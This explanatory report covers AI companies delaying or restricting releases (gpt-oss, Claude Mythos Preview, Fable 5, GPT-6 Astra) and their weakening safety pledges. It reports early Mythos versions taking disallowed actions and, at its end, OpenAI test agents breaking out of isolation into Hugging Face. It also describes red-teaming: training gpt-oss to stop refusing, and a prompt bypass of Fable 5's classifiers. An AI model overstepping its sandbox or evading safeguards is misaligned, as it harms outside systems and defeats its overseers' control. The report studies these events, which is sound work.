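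### Days instead of months in 2025

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team wrote to Amodei, worried that without the right safeguards, the company's next model could help people create bioweapons. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was days from release, and rivals were rushing out their own models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). Anthropic has said it held back the launch.

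This decision involved a specific concern about a finished model, raised by the company's own staff when waiting was inconvenient, which makes it better evidence of restraint than the GPT-2 decision. But the delay was short (Claude 3.7 still came out that month) and hard to see from outside. Bloomberg's article appeared in May, three months after the message. Anthropic published a system card with a section on how it made the release decision, and *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a commentary on the model, notes that Anthropic's tests placed it at ASL-2, which doesn't require the company's stronger protections against bioweapons. Readers could examine the reported results but couldn't tell how long the delay had been.

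Two months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time, from months to days according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and some evaluators had less than a week for testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester, quoted by City AM, called the approach "reckless".

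When asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. But the complaint was about how long testers had, and a framework describes what a company intends to test.

Testing could have become faster since GPT-4 because testers improve with practice and companies can automate tests that people once ran by hand. But the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI was devoting fewer resources to testing and that the process had become less thorough. If so, greater efficiency was not the full explanation. Outsiders could not settle the question because they had only anonymous accounts to weigh against the company's assurances.

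### The open-weight model that OpenAI postponed twice

A few months after that report, OpenAI publicly delayed the launch of its first open-weight model since GPT-2, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in April 2025. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on their own hardware and change it.

OpenAI postponed the launch in June and again in July, when the release was only days away. According to Silicon UK, Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and he was not yet sure how long this would take. He said OpenAI could not pull the weights back once they were out. Quality may also have been a reason, since Aidan Clark, who led the project, said his team wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis". The delay came while DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were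 attracting users with open models, so it had some commercial cost.

OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested it before release. Testing only the released version would have been misleading, because the model refuses dangerous requests and a determined user can train those refusals away. The researchers therefore assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could.

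The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without much loss of general ability. They then trained it for biology, with a web browser and specialist data. For one dataset, they had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

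o3 was a useful comparison because OpenAI had already judged it to be below the High capability threshold.

| Test | Result for the maliciously trained model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the other three |
| Outside biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 model with a browser |
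| Professional hacking puzzles | Slightly better than before the extra training, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, and none for o3 either |

The biology training considerably improved results on some tests. On long questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human expert baseline. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. The hacking training helped little, mostly because the model used its time and tools badly and gave up too early.

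OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release.

The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker might do better with more data or more elaborate tools. They did not give rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could be. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer error. They are more concerned that if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than those already available, the field can cross a dangerous threshold without any single release seeming responsible. The release of GPT-2 had already raised this concern. They recommend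 judging a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

It is less clear what the extra weeks contributed. SecureBio finished its analysis before two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out in July 2025, so its part of the work was probably complete by about the time of the second postponement. OpenAI's own biology tests included both models, so OpenAI must have run at least those comparisons later. The published results do not show that testing in the last few weeks found any fault.

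Still, outsiders had an unusual amount to check: two public postponements, a description of the tests and, eventually, the model itself. Anyone with enough money and skill could repeat the malicious training, but only after the release, when OpenAI could no longer reverse its decision.

### Why open weights got more caution

OpenAI's two open releases, GPT-2 and gpt-oss, had the best documented delays of the period, probably because a company cannot withdraw open weights once it has released them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, tighten its misuse classifiers, or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, so it has less reason to settle every doubt before launch.

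In July 2025, after postponing gpt-oss for the second time but before releasing it, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology. By OpenAI's own assessment, ChatGPT Agent was more dangerous than gpt-oss, but the company could keep control of it because it was hosted.

None of the delays followed a security incident. OpenAI anticipated misuse of GPT-2 and wanted more tests of gpt-oss, while Anthropic's staff worried about bioweapons. The nearest thing to an incident was Bing's strange behaviour in India, which did not stop the launch, if Kokotajlo is right. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's uncertainty about GPT-2 with Anthropic's confidence that it knew what its model could do.

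Developers also announced almost all of these delays themselves, and no outside body had the power to block a launch. This biases the record, because companies have good reason to publicise delays that make them look careful and to keep quiet about tests they cut short. The hurried launches that newspapers reported are therefore unlikely to be the only ones.

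## Written testing commitments and how well companies have kept them

OpenAI had already promised the White House that it would test its models before releasing them when it compressed its GPT-4o tests into one week. That week of testing met the literal terms of the promise. AI companies also made stronger promises, including not to release a model if they could not make it safe enough. Four of the largest companies have since weakened or dropped those stronger promises.

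### From promising tests to promising not to release

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of commitments in July 2023. The central one, quoted by the think tank CNAS (2023), was "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". The tests were to cover misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biology and hacking, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) adds that independent experts would do part of the testing.

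This commitment appeared under a heading about ensuring that products are safe, but the companies promised only to test them and did not say what result would stop a launch. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then in the industry, so it did not require tests from a company whose new model just matched its rivals' best. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

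In May 2024, 16 companies went further at a summit in Seoul. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, sets out the terms. By the next summit, in France in early 2025, each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies had therefore promised to hold models back, but each chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

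Two of the best-known frameworks are older than the Seoul promise. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. OpenAI's (2025) progress report on the summit commitments began its section on frontier risk with the 2023 framework. Seoul can't have prompted that framework, but the deadline may have pushed companies without one to write one.

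The frameworks contain more specific promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features that company frameworks share.

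### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024, including Apple, which joined that July. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had met the indicator.

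The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest (13.3%). Companies scored well on disclosures that also helped them sell a product, and badly on several indicators closer to safety decisions.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
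| Tests for all the risk areas in the commitment | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Empowers its trust and safety team | 2 (Google and Inflection) |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the 17% figure fits its scores for individual companies.

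A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have done the work without disclosing it, and that full openness about security could weaken it. Some high scores are also too generous, because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

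The study cannot show whether testing affected a launch. None of its 30 indicators measures how long the tests lasted or whether a result ever delayed a release, so OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o could not have lowered its score. The closest indicator covers trust and safety teams. A company could earn that point by giving the team enough resources or the authority to act on risks, but OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not earn it.

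The scores also don't show that signing changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that, six months after signing, companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise.

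### Grades for the Seoul signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers many of the companies that signed at Seoul. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public documents and a company survey. The table combines these grades with the original list of signatories in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

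| Company | Signed at Seoul in May 2024 | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes (as Zhipu.ai) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

Signing is a weak predictor of how a company scores. The most basic Seoul promise was to publish a framework by early 2025. More than a year after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had none. The institute also told Mistral to publish a full one.

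The companies that did publish frameworks often left out what would make a promise to hold back a model enforceable. The reviewers found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without top executives' agreement, and they found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision.

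These grades are more subjective than Wang and colleagues' scores. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The institute also has a position of its own. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and the gaps in decision-making matter however they are graded.

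### Gemini 2.5 Pro: released before its model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. Critics said Google had broken its promises to report publicly on its models. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments.

Google told TechCrunch in April that the March launch was an "experimental" release. It said it had run safety tests and would publish the card when the model became generally available. After the open letter, Google said it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

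This defence relies heavily on the word "experimental". Within days of the launch, Google had opened the model to users of its free service, before outsiders could read any account of the tests. If a company can call a widely available model experimental, it can decide for itself when its duty to report begins. Still, the late model card isn't evidence that Google skipped its tests. The White House and Seoul commitments called for public reporting but did not clearly require a report on the day of launch.

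### Grok 4: no safety report at launch

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. They worked for competitors, but their complaint was easy to verify, since there was no report to read.

Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch. Until then, outsiders had only Hendrycks's statement that the tests had taken place, and no results to assess.

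xAI had never signed the White House commitments, so the relevant promise was the one it made at Seoul. There it had agreed to publish a framework with thresholds and to be open about how it applied them. When Grok 4 came out, xAI's framework was still a draft. This makes the case against xAI stronger than the case against Google, which had a framework in place and published its card sooner.

Neither company withdrew its model when it published the results. The late cards describe what each company says it tested, but they don't show whether any result would have stopped the launch.

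### OpenAI's exception for less careful rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes a way to relax its own requirements. Suppose a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that the world would then already be more dangerous, and that its own safeguards could do less to reduce the danger. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that field on three conditions:

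- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI presented this as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to the framework, the third condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

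The conditions offer some protection. OpenAI could not honestly use the exception in secret, and it could not lower its safeguards to the level of a reckless rival's. But it is easy to be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards. The main limit is therefore the first condition, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

That judgement has the weakness that Wallace and colleagues saw in open-weight releases, where each launch may add little risk while the total keeps rising. The exception also rewards speed, because once one company releases a dangerous model, the next can more easily justify a launch.

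The clause resembles a conditional pledge, except that OpenAI's rivals have not agreed to anything in return. A less careful rival can still lead OpenAI to loosen its requirements.

OpenAI's leaders can also reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and launch a model anyway, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove this power.

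### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy promised that the company would not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, one of the clearest commitments in the industry. From version 2.0 in October 2024, a footnote allowed an exception similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

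Anthropic (2026) said the new version of its scaling policy kept what had worked in the old one, improved what had not, and added measures to make its decisions more transparent. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for the company and regular Risk Reports, with rules for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors.

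Amodei argued more fully against stopping in his November essay. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That is still a kind of promise, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and outsiders have no threshold to check it against.

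Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the change as part of a wider erosion of voluntary safety rules before governments had a lasting alternative. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

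Russell's charge overstates what the policies allow. OpenAI's exception, for instance, still forbids a meaningful increase in overall risk. Anthropic's candour also has some value, because if the company would have broken its pledge as soon as a rival pulled ahead, outsiders are better off knowing that in advance. But the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason to hold back that the new policy does not. If it had launched a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and without a less careful rival to justify it, anyone could have embarrassed the company by pointing to the sentence it had broken.

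Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause for situations where competitors are close behind. Outsiders have the most reason to want a pledge in those situations, because a company with a long lead gives up little by waiting.

### What the companies have revised since

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months, starting with version 3.0. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) dates versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 to April 2, April 29 and May 26, and Anthropic put version 3.4 into effect on July 8. The latest version keeps the structure of version 3.0, including the appendix on competitors. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but it also means that a promise may no longer be in force when a difficult launch comes up.

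The roadmap includes some dates that outsiders can check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February, to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic says it met the goal on October 6, 2026, judging by its own comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. This commitment is more concrete than most, but it is a research goal, and missing it would not have stopped a launch.

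EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap also promised a policy on the pace of AI development. Anthropic said rules against deploying dangerous models might also need to address the pace of research. Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining in November, which suggests that a company can hold back without a binding pledge. Companies can also launch a model despite having made such a pledge.

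In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

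Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. The announcement linked to the April 2025 framework, so OpenAI had apparently not replaced its public rules before reaching this level, although it had said it would. It may well have strengthened its safeguards in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a stricter process in which a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. The company also prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back.

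The post is less definite about who takes part in the decision. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviewed a report on every covered model before deployment. Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions the group must review. The wording may be looser because more decisions now need a review, including many made long before a launch.

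## Claude Mythos Preview: four months of restricted access

On April 7, 2026, six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to put on general sale. Anthropic restricted access in response to test results rather than an incident. Its testers had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain such software so that they could start repairs before attackers had a similar tool.

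The decision also did not stem from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a footnote in the model's system card. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the model for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It covered hacking in a separate section of the card. One of the clearest cases of a company holding back a model therefore came from its leaders' judgement, and the policy would not have stopped them from deciding otherwise.

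### What the testers found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team at Anthropic spent several weeks using the model to search for security flaws in software. The team put the model in a sealed-off environment with a program and its source code, asked it to find a flaw, and left it to work. It found thousands that Anthropic considered serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

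Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and have a working one by morning. This is probably the strongest argument against a general release, because it suggests that an attacker would not need much skill.

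Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to have these new abilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they are right, any rival that builds a model better at programming will probably find that it is better at hacking too, so Anthropic could expect its head start to be short.

Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which could not publish the details because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. It offered two partial substitutes. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and matched the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of them. For some flaws, Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and check whether the text has changed since April. This prevents a company from inventing its evidence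 afterwards, but it doesn't show that a flaw is serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested the model and found it better at hacking than any earlier model available, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. But the institute also found that the model couldn't reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks by itself. Such attacks require getting past a company's defences unnoticed, as well as finding flaws in its software.

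### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

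Participants could use the model only for defensive security work, such as scanning their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

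Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before Anthropic's announcement. By then, maintainers had patched the OpenBSD flaw, several flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers), and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg.

Repairs were much slower than discoveries. Anthropic had professionals check the most serious reports before sending them to maintainers, to avoid overwhelming them. This meant that the pace of repairs depended on how fast people could work, however quickly the model could find new flaws.

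A restricted release also relies on every participant to keep its access secure. Unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview. If they did, people outside the organisations Anthropic had approved could use the model.

### How long Anthropic waited

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing |
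| June 9 | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| June 12 | The US government restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| June 26 | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The four-month figure comes from Dario Amodei, who wrote in an October 21 reply to a critic on X that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. He said the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

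The length of the delay depends on when the count begins. Staff started using the early version 15 weeks before the June launch, but Anthropic would have needed some of that time to finish and test the model anyway. Nine weeks passed between the April announcement and the launch. Anthropic had never published a planned launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the wait was extra. It also never released Mythos Preview itself to the public, and in June it instead launched a newer model of the same class, with safeguards against its use for hacking.

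Before Anthropic let its staff use the model widely, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. It had never arranged such a review before. The system card reports that in rare cases, early versions took clearly disallowed actions. Anthropic also admits that it found oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. Outsiders had no official account of the model until April, because Anthropic's latest Risk Report covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6.

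### Fable 5 launches and disappears

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and offered it only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners.

Fable 5's main protection against hacking is a set of misuse classifiers. They block clearly dangerous requests and also ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which could come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic added a safety margin by also blocking many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore reach only the harmless material in that margin. The margin also makes the classifiers interrupt ordinary programming work more often.

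The launch lasted three days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

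Anthropic said at the time that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic and the government apparently disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. On this account, the bypass had only reached into the safety margin and gave attackers nothing new. This argument is good if the tests were sound, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a product to get back on the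 market. The government might also have reasoned that if one bypass had turned up so soon, a worse one could follow.

There was no agreed scale for settling the question, though Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find out about it. The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on added ability.

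Anthropic worked with the government to end the suspension and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

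If the government's testers thought the old safeguards were so strong, it is unclear why the model had to go offline. Relations between the two sides were already poor. Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* noted in May that Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over military use of its technology. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as "a fragile truce". This doesn't show that politics caused the order, but the government published no reasons for it, so outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

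The suspension was very different from Anthropic's own delay, because the government imposed it after the launch, using export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to defend critical software, though some American organisations got it back two weeks later.

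### Caution, a shortage of chips, or marketing?

Anthropic attributed the original delay to caution. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company had worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to build a complete attack from a flaw. They called this ability "one of our primary motivations" for the careful rollout.

Some observers suspected, plausibly, that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to offer the model to everyone. Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and larger models generally cost more to run. Anthropic apparently still had reason to ration Fable 5 when it returned in July, even though the safety dispute had been settled. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly usage limit on it at first, and after a week they had to pay for it separately.

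But a shortage of chips doesn't explain who got access. A company that is short of capacity can raise the price or run a waiting list. It has little reason to give away up to $100 million of usage or to choose customers by whether they maintain critical software. If Anthropic couldn't have served everyone in April, though, it gave up less revenue by waiting than the size of the market would suggest.

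Some people immediately suspected marketing. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won’t Be Released* relayed the complaint that talking up a model's dangers is a way of advertising its power, and recalled OpenAI's similar claims about GPT-2. News of the model had leaked before the announcement, and Gizmodo's writer had wondered whether the leak was deliberate. The writer became more inclined to think it was genuine after Anthropic also leaked the source code of its programming tool.

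The company had a product to sell. In May, Mint described it as racing to make Mythos ready for the market while preparing to list its shares. According to Tech Trenches, AI companies have made the same plea since 2019, that their technology is dangerous and somebody should regulate it.

thezvi admitted to taking Anthropic's word for the danger, but gave reasons. The company had demonstrated numerous flaws in public, and the world's largest technology and security firms had agreed to take part. If the claims were false, he argued, the whole project would quickly backfire. The British test results also count against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger. They can't rule out marketing as a motive, though, since a true claim can make excellent publicity.

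A better test is whether Anthropic gave up much by delaying, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic had released two more Opus models by the time Fable 5 came out, so it had new products to sell while it waited. Outsiders also disagreed about how far ahead Anthropic was. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who compared the model with its rivals on an index that combines many benchmarks. Naam concluded that Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead, though the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis meant much. If Naam is right, Amodei's estimate of a lead of several months looks too high, but Anthropic could also have lost its whole lead by waiting.

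Amodei listed the Mythos delay among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several of the nine cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

Caution best explains the choice of partners, the limit to defensive work, and the wait for safeguards. Neither a chip shortage nor a publicity campaign required any of these. But limited capacity and good publicity probably made the decision to restrict access easier, so the decision is weaker evidence of restraint.

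### What the delay achieved

The delay was supposed to give defenders time to fix the most important flaws, but they can't have had time to fix every flaw. By April 7, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found. Anthropic's disclosure rules let it wait up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before publishing the details, so it could keep a flaw it reported on April 7 secret until August 20, ten weeks after Fable 5's launch.

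The deadline for the promised Glasswing report, July 6, also fell after the launch. Anthropic had not named a number of repairs that had to come first, so the launch did not depend on any measure of progress that outsiders could check. For a project meant to buy time for repairs, this is its biggest weakness as a commitment. A simple rule, such as waiting until maintainers had patched half of the critical flaws, would have told everyone what the delay was for and when it should end. (It would also have let a few slow maintainers hold up the launch, so Anthropic had some reason to avoid one.)

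The safeguards are the better documented result. In April, Anthropic said it needed better ways to detect and block dangerous outputs, and would first try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. By June 30, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But Amazon's bypass showed that the protection had gaps, as Anthropic had predicted when it said no model could be made fully resistant.

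In one sense, the restriction never ended, because Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public in June but continued to reserve its full hacking ability for approved users. On October 6 it expanded that arrangement into a programme with three levels of access for security professionals, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Restricting the hacking ability is arguably better than delaying the whole model, because ordinary users get the model's other abilities and the company keeps some of its sales.

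Restricting access works only while rivals lack the same ability or restrict it too. In April, the UK institute warned that comparable models were probably not far behind, The Decoder reported. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders had had about six months since the Glasswing announcement to fix flaws. Attackers could now use GLM-5.3 to look for the remaining ones without getting Anthropic's approval or getting past its classifiers.

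## GPT-6 Astra: a break-in, a pause and a release

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's testers found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra had no part in the break-in, but OpenAI responded to both problems at once. It released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it first warned the public about the model.

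### The break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how much the models could do. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and each other.

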